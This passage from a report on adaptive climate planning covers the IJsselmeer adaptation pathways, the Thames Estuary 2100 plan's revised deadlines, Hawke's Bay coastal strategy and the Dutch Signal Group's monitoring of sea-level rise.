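| Manage lake levels more flexibly | 2030–2040 | none or minor |
| Send more Rhine water down the IJssel in droughts | 2040 | none or minor |
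| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | none or minor |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods | 2060–2070 | low |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | low |
| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods and adapt structures | 2100 | moderate |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring | after 2100 | moderate |
| **Less demand for fresh water** | | |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | low |
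| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | moderate |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | after 2100 | low |

Lake levels in the table are relative to a fixed reference level. To compare such different actions, the researchers expressed the country's needs as a depth of lake water. They took from earlier model studies how many centimetres of the lake the country would use in an average, dry or extremely dry year in 2050 and 2100, and assumed steady change in between.

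As an invented example of how this produces a date, suppose the lake can spare 30 centimetres and a dry summer uses 22 centimetres in 2010. If use rises steadily to 38 centimetres by 2050, it passes 30 in 2030. If it rises only to 30 centimetres, it reaches the limit in 2050. The sell-by date is then 2030 to 2050, and an action that makes another 10 centimetres available makes both dates later. There were no model results for the actions that reduce demand, so regional water authorities helped the researchers convert the effects of those actions into centimetres.

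The estimates suggested that current policy would meet its objectives for about 30 years and small improvements would add about 10. Haasnoot and colleagues wanted only approximate timings for tipping points, such as an average of 50 years with a range of 40 to 60.

Even so, the figure of 30 years changed considerably before the paper appeared. New model results showed that the pathways met a much stricter standard than the researchers had set, allowing a shortage only about once in 100 years. Under the intended standard of once in ten years, current policy could last about 50 years. The choice of standard therefore affected the date more than all the small improvements together.

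### How to read the map

In step 5, planners combine the actions into pathways and draw a map that resembles a metro map. Each action has its own coloured line, and time runs from left to right. A reader starts on the line for current policy and can follow it to its terminal, which marks the adaptation tipping point, or change to another action at a transfer station before then. Any continuous route from left to right is a pathway.

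Haasnoot and colleagues explain the map with an invented example. Current policy misses its targets after four years, and planners can then choose among four actions:

- Actions A and D each meet the targets for the next 100 years in every scenario.
- Action B reaches its tipping point after about five years, so planners would soon have to change again.
- Action C lasts 100 years in most scenarios. In scenario X it fails early, and planners would have to change to another action.

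Planners who choose C are betting that scenario X won't happen. That may still be sensible if C is cheap and they can change to A or D in time. They can't judge this from the map alone, because every pathway on it meets the same minimum standard. A scorecard beside the map therefore lists the costs and side effects of each of the nine possible pathways.

The IJsselmeer map shows the ten freshwater actions, with those that reduce demand on one side of the current policy and those that increase supply on the other. Actions that soon fail lie near the middle, with longer-lasting ones towards the top and bottom. The map has two time axes, one for Warm and one for Crowd, so the same terminal has a different date in each scenario. Faint colours mark routes that are possible but illogical, such as starting with a very large project that may never be needed and that the government could build later.

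The terminals do not include lead times, so planners have to count back from them to find each decision node. The Maeslant barrier reaches the end of its design life from 2070, and the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging estimates that preparing, deciding on and building a replacement takes 20 to 30 years. To have the new barrier in 2070, the government would have to start preparing between 2040 and 2050.

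Planners may also have reason to switch policies long before the current one reaches its tipping point. *Adaptive flood risk management planning based on a comprehensive flood risk conceptualisation* reports research finding that the Netherlands could continue its current flood policy for several centuries at least, but that other combinations of measures might work better and cost less. Because the map only shows how long a policy can last, planners need the scorecard to judge whether it is still worth keeping.

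### Pumps, lake levels and lock-in

An early choice can remove later options or make them too expensive to take. Planners call this lock-in, and at the IJsselmeer it arises from the choice between the two actions for flood safety. If the government lets the lake rise with the sea, the lake can still drain by gravity, and the extra water is available in droughts. But the dikes around the lake must then be higher, and shallow water where birds and fish live may disappear. If the government instead installs large pumps to keep the lake at its present level, it avoids those effects but gives up the extra storage.

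Choosing the pumps would rule out the three freshwater actions that depend on a higher lake. Two of these would work only until some time between 2050 and 2090, but the third, raising the lake to +1.1 metres, is one of only four freshwater actions that would work until 2100 or later. The other three of those four would require ships to cope with a lower lake in droughts, farmers to grow different crops, or landowners to give up farmland. A department responsible only for flood safety could have good reasons to choose the pumps and overlook the effect on the water supply.

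Other parts of the delta are connected in similar ways. Sending more Rhine water down the IJssel helps the lake but leaves less in the branches that flow west. With less river water to hold back the salt there, the freshwater intake at Gouda becomes less reliable. The western region might then need water from the IJsselmeer.

Haasnoot and colleagues preferred a higher lake for safety but did not expect it to be necessary before 2080, so they looked for cheap ways to keep it possible. Planning rules could require anyone who builds on the lake side of the dikes to allow for higher water. When sluices and dams wear out, engineers could design the replacements for a range of lake levels. In assumption-based planning, these are hedging actions, and they cost little compared with raising the lake now.

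The choice has turned out to be less strict than the 2013 map implied. The Afsluitdijk now has pumps, and Dutch policy also keeps open the option of raising the average winter level by 30 centimetres after 2050. According to the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging, some water could then still drain by gravity for somewhat longer. Once the sea has risen by a metre, the lake will depend entirely on pumps, which could maintain either the present level or the higher one until the sea has risen by 5 metres. The programme says the government should prepare large decisions now, including one on more freedom to vary the lake's level.

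### Preferred pathways and a plan

A complete map can contain far more routes than anyone could discuss. In step 6, planners select two to four preferred pathways that reflect different values. Haasnoot and colleagues used three simplified outlooks from earlier research on culture and water:

- Hierarchists trust the government to control water, and prefer actions that manage lake levels and water use.
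- Egalitarians put the environment and fairness first, and prefer to reduce demand by changing crops or moving farms.
- Individualists trust markets and technology, and prefer more efficient water use and new crop varieties.

The three groups' preferred routes share some sections and then separate at decision points. The researchers found three of these points: at the end of current policy, after a slight rise in the lake with existing structures, and after more efficient water use. All three groups could accept efficient water use as the first action without agreeing about 2080, so the government can put off that argument until a later decision point.

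Step 7 adds contingency actions to help keep a pathway on course. If the plan might later rely on salt-tolerant crops, the government could subsidise farmers who try them early. It could also limit the water supply and make farmers responsible for finding enough. If it raises the lake, it could build shallow zones and islands to replace lost habitat. Planners also choose signposts and triggers in this step. For instance, the researchers suggested monitoring the area of farmland and the crops grown on it, which change slowly and are easy to measure. The Netherlands later set up a group to monitor signals for its national water plans.

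In step 8, the planners put all this into a plan that separates what to do now from what can wait. For the IJsselmeer, the government would start with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use, support research into new crops, and protect the option of a higher lake. The plan should also make use of good opportunities. For example, improving a sluice costs less during major maintenance, and voters are more likely to support spending on water after a drought. Steps 9 and 10 put the first actions into effect and begin the monitoring, with later actions starting only when their triggers are reached.

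Haasnoot and colleagues call the case illustrative and a first, tentative test. They made many simplifying assumptions, considered only the main actions in one part of the delta, and had no fast model of the lower Rhine to test whole sequences. They took most of the numbers from expert judgment and older studies. The case shows only that people can carry out the steps on a realistic problem and that doing so reveals connections such as the one between pumps and fresh water.

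### Whose goals, and who decides?

The IJsselmeer case also had advantages that many planning problems lack. Dutch law sets flood standards for each area, and one national government can pay for pumps and dikes. Wise, Fazey and colleagues (2014), in *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change*, argue that pathways studies had mostly dealt with places like this, where the goals and the decision-makers were clear. Such studies generally assume that existing institutions can adapt, so they look for solutions such as a better dike or a different crop and leave aside the political and social conditions that make some people vulnerable.

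In their example, coastal councils in Australia must choose between protecting property from the sea and retreating, but they have little money or staff, and state policies are ambiguous and not binding. The few councils that had acted used planning rules, largely to limit their legal liability and protect public assets. A pathways map could show such a council when its sea wall would fail, but it would not settle who pays for a retreat or whether the council has the power to order one.

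Wise and colleagues call the method powerful where goals are settled and the decision-maker has the power to act. In other cases, they want planners to ask whether the institutions themselves need to change, and to invite more people to say what the goals should be.

Part of the reply is that the method does not require experts to set the goals. Each group can say what change it would find unacceptable, and planners can calculate a tipping point for each answer. PIK includes informal preferences, such as protecting a cultural identity, among the thresholds that planners could use. In *Verkenning van adaptatiepaden voor de Nationale Klimaatadaptatiestrategie 2026*, Kolen, Lugt and colleagues explored pathways for the 2026 Dutch national climate adaptation strategy with the help of participants in three workshops. Planners can also draw different routes for different values, as in the three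 outlooks for the IJsselmeer.

That reply works better for disagreements about means than about ends, because the hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist routes all satisfy the same definition of success. The map has no route for a farmer who would accept a shortage every five years to keep the present crops. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend exploring several targets when policymakers leave theirs vague. Planners could draw another map with a different target, but someone must still choose between the maps.

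Dutch planners ran into this problem despite their strong institutions. In *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017) drew on surveys, interviews and their own work in the Dutch and British programmes. They found that pathways kept decisions moving towards an approved long-term plan and won political support for keeping options open. They were partly judging their own work, but they also reported where it failed. Planners put the pathways for fresh water on hold because they found it hard to set tipping points without precise goals. They could calculate a threshold for flood defence from legal standards, but had no such standards for fresh water, where Kwadijk and colleagues had expected problems sooner.

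## The Thames Estuary and Hawke's Bay: adaptive plans in force

The British programme in that study, Thames Estuary 2100, is the plan for protecting London from tidal floods. The government approved it in 2012, and the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, runs it. Councils, landowners and ministers have had more than a decade to follow the plan, and the Agency's reviews show why it made changes.

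### Walls, gates and a limit on closures

Storms in the North Sea can push extra water up the Thames at high tide, causing a storm tide. About 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. Upstream of the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, the walls keep out ordinary high tides and the Barrier keeps out storm tides. The walls downstream are higher because they have to keep out both.

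The Agency closes the Barrier when it forecasts that a tide would come over the upstream walls. As the sea rises, ordinary high tides will reach that height more often. Each closure holds up ships and leaves less time for maintenance, so the gates could become less reliable as London needs them more. The Agency therefore wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year. Raising the upstream walls would let it leave the gates open on more tides.

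Storm tides are a separate problem. The Barrier is high enough to protect central London from a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but the Agency expects it to fall below the required standard around 2070.

### Seven options for the Barrier

The planners of 2012 based their dates on a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, but designed the plan to adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. The Environment Agency now uses a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, from the highest scenario in the 2018 national climate projections. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options for the period after 2070, which fall into four types.

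| Option | Possible sites | The Agency's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade the existing Barrier | present site | similar balance of costs and benefits to the next two types |
| Store flood water on marshes and upgrade the Barrier later | four marsh areas, plus the present site | needs more reliable flood forecasts |
| Build a new barrier with one set of gates | Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, both downstream | similar balance of costs and benefits to the first two types |
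| Use two sets of gates, with locks for boats | either new site, or a conversion of the existing Barrier | too expensive on current projections |

The Agency must choose by 2040. It expects to need the last type by 2120 whatever it chooses, because raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much. The gates might eventually have to close on every high tide, so boats would need locks, and operators would need a second set of gates to use while they repaired the first. The Agency can move to this type from any of the cheaper options, so its decision in 2040 restricts later choices less than the choice of pumps does at the IJsselmeer.

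Land is harder to keep available. The Agency has marked out 4 square kilometres around Long Reach and 7 around Gravesend Reach as areas where a new barrier might go, and wants the land it needs to be ready for 2050. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to land for all of them, and developers also want land in the estuary. This is a hedging action, like the Dutch rules for building beside the lake, but probably more expensive.

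### What the Agency monitors

Under the schedule in *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. There are ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of walls and other defences
- the operation of the Barrier
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and deposition of mud and sand
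- habitat
- the social, cultural and commercial value of the river
- attitudes to flood risk

A few of these include numbers. For instance, the planners assumed that by 2040 forecasters would predict every high tide to within 20 centimetres. With less accurate forecasts, the Agency has to close the gates as a precaution on tides that turn out to be harmless, which uses up some of the 50 closures. If forecasts don't improve enough, it may have to raise the upstream walls sooner. In assumption-based planning terms, forecast accuracy is a signpost for one of the plan's assumptions.

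The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for raising the downstream walls as a 1-in-1,000-year water level of more than 5.24 metres above the national reference level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. Statisticians estimate this level from past records rather than reading it directly from a tide gauge, so the estimate can change even when the sea does not. The threshold seems to be an adaptation tipping point more than a trigger, since the Agency's matching date of 2040 is its deadline for finishing the work.

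Several indicators were of little use at first. At the time of its five-year review, summarised in *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the Agency had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide, and had no results on how well councils were considering flood risk in their planning. For public attitudes, it relied on a national survey that might not represent people living beside the Thames.

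### The winter of 2013–14

The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. It had never before closed more than 24 times in a year. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that the Agency had breached its limit for the first time. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, called for a review of the city's flood plans.

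However, the limit applies to the average over many years. In its 2016 review, the Environment Agency attributed the extra closures to high river flows after record rainfall. Carbon Brief explained that operators can shut the gates at low tide to keep the sea out and leave room for river water. The Agency concluded that the winter was not part of an existing trend and left every date in the plan unchanged.

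That was probably the right decision. If the plan had required work on higher walls to begin after any year with 50 closures, one wet winter would have triggered it, a clear case of regretful action. Under a cautious rule, though, a real increase could go unnoticed for a long time, because closures vary so much from year to year. The Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), still found no statistically significant increase in closures, although the tide gauge at Southend showed the sea rising by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911.

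### Which dates moved, and why

The Agency first changed the plan in April 2023 and describes the changes in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have that option working, and raise downstream walls again | 2070 | 2070 |
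| Raise upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The heights stayed the same. The Agency fixes how high each wall must be and lets new evidence change only the date by which it must reach that height, much as the Dutch researchers separated a policy's threshold from its date.

*Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes how the Agency and the University of Southampton used a computer model in 2021 and 2022 to simulate many possible futures for the Barrier. The model combines sea-level rise with storm surges, river flows, better or worse forecasting, and the natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than others. Planners used the results to estimate when closures would reach an average of 50 a year. Based on these estimates, which included new climate data and the peaks of the tidal cycles, they brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years.

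The limit of 50 therefore affected the plan only through a forecast. The Agency set a date from a high projection, without waiting for closures to reach the limit or even start rising. This is close to the RAND rule of counting back from the earliest plausible failure. It makes sense for walls along many kilometres of city riverside, because by the time the observed average reached 50 it would be too late to start work.

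The decision on the Barrier moved for a different reason. The Agency still expected to need the new option by 2070, but concluded that planning and approval would take longer than it had allowed, so it increased the time between decision and operation from 20 years to 30. It also now allows 10 to 15 years for planning the downstream walls, up from five. Both changes came from a better understanding of how slowly the organisations involved can act, which tide gauges could not have revealed.

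However, the 2021 review used a lower starting estimate for storm tides, which on its own suggested that work on the downstream walls could be delayed. The Agency also considered other studies, including one on how storm tides travel up the estuary, and kept the 2040 deadline. It dropped its earlier preference for two of the Barrier options after an economic review found that all the options were closer in costs and benefits than the Agency had thought.

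In these cases, no observed reading reached a pre-set trigger and started an action. Every change of date came from a scheduled review. The nearest example was a missed maintenance target. The Agency wanted 98 percent of the walls and embankments to be in their required condition, and the 2021 review found that 97.5 percent were. The Agency responded by prioritising repairs to the defences that fell short, which is ordinary upkeep and did not change the pathway.

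### An earlier end for the Barrier?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 (summarised by the local news site Greenwich Wire, 2026). Engineers originally expected the Barrier to last until 2030, and the Agency later judged it could work until 2070. Officials now think heavier use than expected is wearing it out sooner. They also expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035.

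These dates would leave the plan too little time. A new barrier could take 30 years to build, so a decision in 2040 to have one by 2070 leaves no margin for delay. If London needs the barrier between 2050 and 2060, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030. The Agency moved the date for the upstream walls to 2050 to keep the average number of closures below 50, so if the average reaches 50 by 2035, the walls could be 15 years late.

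The report warrants some caution because it relies on what unnamed officials told a newspaper, and its claim of unexpectedly heavy use is hard to reconcile with the 2021 finding that closures had not significantly increased. Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* gives more than 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year, so the forecast for 2035 implies roughly a tenfold increase. This is possible, since the Agency has long expected closures to accelerate as the sea rises, but the records up to 2020 do not show that the increase had begun.

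The Agency last updated its guidance on the Barrier in December 2025, and still gave 2040 for the decision and 2070 for the replacement. Caroline Douglass, its director for flood risk, told the *Financial Times* that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier. The Agency had added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection earlier the same month. The next full update of the plan is due to start by 2030, the end of the period in which the officials' dates would require a decision.

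### Who owns the walls, and who pays

Even a well-timed decision depends on people the Agency does not control. It maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's walls and embankments, or 39 percent by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. Within London, an act of 1879 allows the Agency to repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside London, it has no such express powers. Rosanes reports doubts inside the Agency about whether it can raise the upstream walls at all, given how many landowners would have to agree.

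Money is a larger problem. The Agency's published estimate for all the work up to 2100 is £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012. According to Rosanes, officials now think a replacement barrier alone could cost at least £20 billion, up from earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion, and nobody has settled how to pay for it. In *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*, the Agency gave itself until 2025 to produce an investment strategy and list the steps needed to reach a decision on the Barrier.

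The plan's advisory group had already raised the problem in a letter to the environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey. The letter, summarised in UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, asked for a long-term funding solution and for the plan to have legal force in land-use decisions. Without them, the Agency can miss its decision node even if it has identified it exactly.

The plan is already affecting some residents, long before any new barrier is built. By 2035 the Agency intends to stop closing the gates for smaller river floods, which will mean fewer closures but remove protection that parts of west London now have. It has promised to work out alternatives with the people affected. It has also advised against ground-floor homes near the Barrier, and Greenwich Council now proposes taller buildings along a stretch of river where local groups had hoped for low ones.

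### Hawke's Bay: pathways before funding

A national agency started the Thames plan, whereas local people chose the pathways in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of New Zealand's North Island. The Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy covers the shore on both sides of Napier, where erosion and flooding threaten several small settlements. In 2014 the regional council and the councils of Napier and Hastings set up a joint committee with Māori representatives to plan for the period up to 2120.

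Two community panels, one for the northern part of the coast and one for the southern, compared the options in 2017 and made their recommendations early in 2018. For each stretch of coast they proposed a sequence of three steps, covering roughly the first 20 years, the next 30 and the last 50. Some sequences start with adding gravel to the beach and building groynes to hold it there, and end with managed retreat, which means moving homes and roads away from the sea. The panels chose these sequences before anyone had settled the triggers for moving from one step to the next, and working out those triggers became a separate task.

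The councils then had to decide who would pay. A regional council can spread the cost across the whole region, including people who live far from the sea, while a city or district council can charge only its own ratepayers. The councils asked Raynor Asher, a retired High Court judge, to review the question, and in 2021 he recommended that the regional council take the lead on coastal hazards. The regional council had not yet put a funding proposal to the public when Cyclone Gabrielle flooded much of the region in February 2023, and recovery work took priority.

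Nine years after the committee first met, no trigger had started an action in Hawke's Bay either. A cyclone and arguments over funding had determined how fast the plan progressed. A trigger for the second step would have made little difference while the councils had not agreed how to pay for the first.

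## The Dutch Signal Group: choosing what to monitor

The Hawke's Bay panels left the choice of triggers for later. In the Netherlands, a standing group of experts called the Signal Group works on what to monitor. It is part of the national Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and water shortages and follows an adaptive plan based on pathways maps. The group advises on when the programme should carry out the plan faster or revise it.

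In 2018 the group had ten members, from institutes that study climate, water and the economy. It normally advises the Delta Commissioner, the official in charge of the programme, once a year, but ministers and regional authorities make the decisions. The programme reviews its strategy every six years and can change it sooner if a signal is serious enough. The Signal Group considers when the next actions should start and whether they are still the right ones, while a separate monitoring group checks whether people carried out the plan and whether it worked.

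### Five design questions

In their 2018 paper on monitoring, Haasnoot and colleagues give an insiders' account of how the programme chose its signposts. It worked through five questions:

1. Which decisions, tipping points and assumptions does the plan depend on? For example, the plan assumes that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because a larger flow would flood Germany first.
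2. What could bring a decision forward or make an assumption fail? Higher German dikes, for instance, would let more water through. To avoid thinking only about the weather, the planners used a grid that also covered the economy, new knowledge and public preferences.
3. What could somebody measure to detect those developments? Raw measurements often need processing. A river's flow on one day reveals little about drought, but its average flow over a summer is useful.
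4. Would these signposts give a reliable signal in time?
5. Which combination of them would convince the people who have to act?

The answers filled two long lists, one for floods and one for fresh water. People outside the design team wanted a short overview with a reason for each choice. Inspired by the Thames plan's ten indicators, the planners merged the lists and separated the signposts they needed from those that only helped explain them.

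### What makes a good signpost

Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by five criteria. It should be measurable, and timely enough for the next action to be prepared and carried out. It should be reliable, rarely giving a false alarm or missing a real change. It should also be convincing to decision-makers and connected to an institution that can act on it.

The last two Dutch criteria concern the people who receive the evidence, whereas RAND's two tests, that a signpost should be unambiguous and genuine, concern only the evidence itself. The Dutch planners had less reason to worry about deception, since nobody can fake a rise in sea level, and more reason to worry about being ignored, because their programme depends on ministries, provinces, municipalities and water boards.

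A signpost that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Flood damage would convince almost anyone that a dike was too low, but by then it would be too late to raise the dike. The planners therefore combined two kinds of signpost. Environment signposts track outside conditions that could make a policy fail, such as global sea level. Performance signposts track how well the policy meets its objectives.

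| Concern | Environment signpost | Performance signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | average level of the world's oceans | how often the Maeslant barrier closes |
| Drought | shortfall of rain compared with evaporation | drought damage |
| River floods | average river flow | flood damage |

Environment signposts usually give an earlier signal because they are closer to the cause and fewer other things affect them. Closures of the Maeslant barrier, for example, depend on storms as well as sea level, and a wet winter pushed closures of the Thames Barrier to 50. Flood damage can rise because people have built more houses. But performance signposts are more persuasive, since officials are held accountable for floods and shortages, not for sea level. Some signposts fall between the two, such as the number of alarms the Maeslant barrier's operators receive. Alarms are more frequent than closures,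 so counting them should reveal a change sooner.

The place of measurement matters because Dutch tide gauges alone would not have shown that global sea level rise was accelerating. *Impact of high-end sea level rise scenarios on storm surge barriers*, a Delft master's thesis (op ’t Landt, 2018), reported that the oceans were rising by 3.3 millimetres a year and accelerating, while the sea off the Dutch coast was rising by only 1.9 millimetres a year and showed no acceleration yet. The difference was partly due to North Sea winds and to the melting of Greenland's ice sheet, which attracts less water towards nearby coasts as it shrinks.

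Combining measurements from many places can also make a trend easier to see. The group (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024) examined ten rivers in north-western Europe with similar climates and found that low flows had fallen strongly, mostly since 1996. The Rhine's average summer flow was already near or below the bottom of the range that a dry scenario gave for 2050. The group advised the programme to study whether it should revise its scenarios and start freshwater measures sooner. It also wanted to know how much of the decline came from people taking more water out of the rivers. High flows showed no rising trend, so the analysis gave no reason to speed up work on flood defences.

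### Why trigger values are missing

The Delta Programme did not set trigger values for its signposts, and treated the detection of a trend as a signal. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) showed how hard it is to define more precise signals in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*. In 2014 they interviewed six people from water authorities, the Delta Programme, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation about fresh water from the IJsselmeer. The interviewees could easily list assumptions behind the policy, but they came up with only ten triggers, several of which relied on words such as "often" or "frequently". The interviews produced no description of what to expect before a trigger was reached, so there was nothing to serve as an early signal.

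The problem was partly technical, because deciding how dry the climate must become before a water policy fails takes models and specialist research. It was also political. One regional water authority suggested reconsidering the policy when the lake frequently supplied less water than the region required, but that depends on agreement about how much the region may legitimately require. The nature organisation would accept no decline in species. Officials may also prefer a vague target because a precise one leaves them less room to negotiate.

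Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend collaborative monitoring, in which the parties decide together who monitors what, and for whom. Researchers would work out the technical values, while politicians and responsible public bodies would set the political ones. Local organisations would need something in return for collecting data that mostly helps national planners.

Local staff can also see how a policy changes in practice. At one water company, replacements above a cost limit needed central approval, so engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below it. The equipment became more reliable, but costs went up. Monitoring that covered only the signposts in the original plan could easily have missed this.

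### The warning from Antarctica

In its first findings, in 2017, the Signal Group warned that the sea might rise faster than the programme's scenarios assumed. In 2009, the Dutch environmental assessment agency had thought that the country could cope for centuries even with a rise of 1.5 metres per century, which it considered the worst case (Ligtvoet, Knoop and colleagues, *Flood protection in the Netherlands*).

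Research by Robert DeConto and David Pollard in 2016 suggested that the worst case for sea level rise was worse than previously thought. Floating ice shelves slow the flow of Antarctic ice into the sea. In DeConto and Pollard's model, meltwater forces open cracks in the shelves until they break up. This exposes ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight, and the ice behind them retreats inland. According to op ’t Landt, the research shows the large contribution to sea level beginning around 2050, when most of the shelves could be gone.

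Using these results, op ’t Landt projected a median rise on the Dutch coast of 81 centimetres by 2100 with moderate emissions and 128 centimetres with high emissions. The high-emission projection included a 5 percent chance of a rise above 214 centimetres. In 2018 the water research institute Deltares explored the consequences on behalf of the Delta Commissioner. De Ingenieur's *Accelerated sea level rise poses a major challenge to the Dutch delta* reported that maintaining the coastline could take twenty times as much sand as it did then, and that the country would need a "Plan B" within ten years.

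### Why the first answer was more research

The programme left its schedule of actions unchanged and commissioned research. In their evaluation of the group, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg*, Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk (2022) report that the ministry strongly doubted whether such a weak signal justified even studying changes to the plan. The minister and the Delta Commissioner nevertheless started the six-year research programme on sea-level rise in 2019.

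The signal was weak by the programme's own standard, which was whether models and observations agreed and whether theory could explain the change. The Antarctic result came from a model, and Dutch tide gauges did not yet show faster sea level rise. The group's 2019 advice noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had that year placed the more extreme scenarios outside its likely range (Deltaprogramma, 2019).

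Haasnoot and colleagues consider a weak signal enough to justify research or preparation, but want stronger evidence before a government builds something large and expensive. They accept weaker evidence for building if construction takes 20 to 30 years and being late would cause severe harm. Choosing research was therefore reasonable only if the Netherlands still had time to use the results.

### Faster rise, same construction time

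If the sea rises faster, a policy reaches its sell-by date sooner, but its replacement takes just as long to build. For example, a barrier might work until the sea has risen another 60 centimetres, and its replacement might take 25 years to plan and build.

| Speed of rise | Time until the tipping point | Time until the decision node |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mm a year | 100 years | 75 years |
| 12 mm a year | 50 years | 25 years |
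| 24 mm a year | 25 years | none |

When the rate of sea level rise doubles from 6 to 12 millimetres a year, the barrier's remaining life halves, but the time available before a decision falls by two-thirds. Planners must use some of that time to confirm that the sea is rising faster. If confirmation took 15 years, they would have 60 years left to decide at 6 millimetres a year and 10 years at 12 millimetres.

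The figures for the Maeslant barrier are similar. According to op ’t Landt, it would stop meeting its safety standard once the sea has risen 30 centimetres, which is expected around 2055. If a replacement takes 20 to 30 years, as the Dutch research programme estimates, work on it would have to start between 2025 and 2035. But op ’t Landt also found affordable improvements, such as closing the barrier faster and making failures during closure less likely. With these, the barrier could last until the sea had risen 61 centimetres, around 2077, and the decision could wait until between 2047 and 2057.

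The improvements thus gain about 22 years, which leaves time for research. They do much less for beaches. Engineers can maintain a beach by adding sand as the sea rises, so the amount they need each year depends directly on how fast it rises. That helps explain why the Deltares study found such a large effect for beaches.

### What the research changed

In June 2026 the minister reported the research programme's results to parliament in *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). The researchers had tested Dutch policy against fixed rises of between half a metre and 5 metres. By the time they finished, scientists were narrowing the range of emission scenarios at both ends, and some sea levels might be reached later than expected. As in the earlier Dutch work on tipping points, this affected only the dates at which those levels would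 be reached.

The ministry concluded that sea-level rise does not yet require a decision to change the flood-defence strategy for this century. Like the Maeslant barrier, the Eastern Scheldt barrier will need replacing between 2070 and 2100 because of its age, by which time the sea may have risen about 70 centimetres. Even under the current strategy, after a rise of 1 metre, 60 percent of the main flood defences, or more than 2,100 kilometres, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050.

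The research did lead to some hedging. In December 2024, public authorities agreed to update the strips of land they keep free for future dike reinforcement. The government's 2025 draft spatial plan calls for careful use of sand reserves in the North Sea, where other activities compete for space. Three dike projects tested designs that engineers can enlarge later.

Officials were also using the findings in the Delta Programme's second six-yearly review, which was still under way in June 2026. The ministry intends to set out the next steps in its national water programme for 2028 to 2033. In *Advies aan DGWB inzake tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging*, ENW, a network of flood-protection experts, welcomed the knowledge programme's timelines of future problems and possible measures, but noted that none covered the Wadden Sea area.

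The Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma reported in 2024 that, with very high emissions, Dutch meteorologists put the upper end of sea level rise on the Dutch coast at 2.5 metres by 2100 and 5.8 metres by 2150. The IPCC's corresponding figure for 2100 was 2.2 metres. With low emissions, the upper end was 1.6 metres by 2150, although the group thought this might underestimate the loss of Antarctic ice. The group advised the programme to keep its adaptive approach and monitor more intensively for signs of approaching tipping points in the climate.

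### Would the regular reviews have been enough?

Some stakeholders told the planners that they did not need a separate system to look for signals. The Delta Programme already used scenarios to explore the future and monitored and updated its plans every six years.

Scenarios could not have replaced the group here, because the group was warning that the scenarios themselves were too narrow. It raised a similar concern in 2024 about the Atlantic current that brings warm water to Europe. Several recent studies suggested that the current could collapse sooner than the IPCC expected. A collapse would cool the Netherlands and raise the sea level further. The group asked the programme to include this possibility in its next scenarios. It may not be able to do much more, because abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal beforehand, as Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge.

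The argument about six-yearly reviews is stronger. Seas and rivers change slowly, and on the Thames every change of date came from a scheduled review. If the Dutch had waited for their first review in 2020, the research might have started only a year or so later. But the early signal was still useful, because the research took six years and even that short delay could have made the final results too late for the 2026 review.

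It is less certain that the Signal Group deserves the credit. Some of the people Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk interviewed said the research programme came from the group's warning, while others said it was already on the way. Six of the 15 interviewees seriously doubted the group's added value. In a survey of the Dutch water-planning community, two-thirds of the 152 respondents did not know the group. The programme announced eight indicators in 2018, but the group never monitored them systematically.

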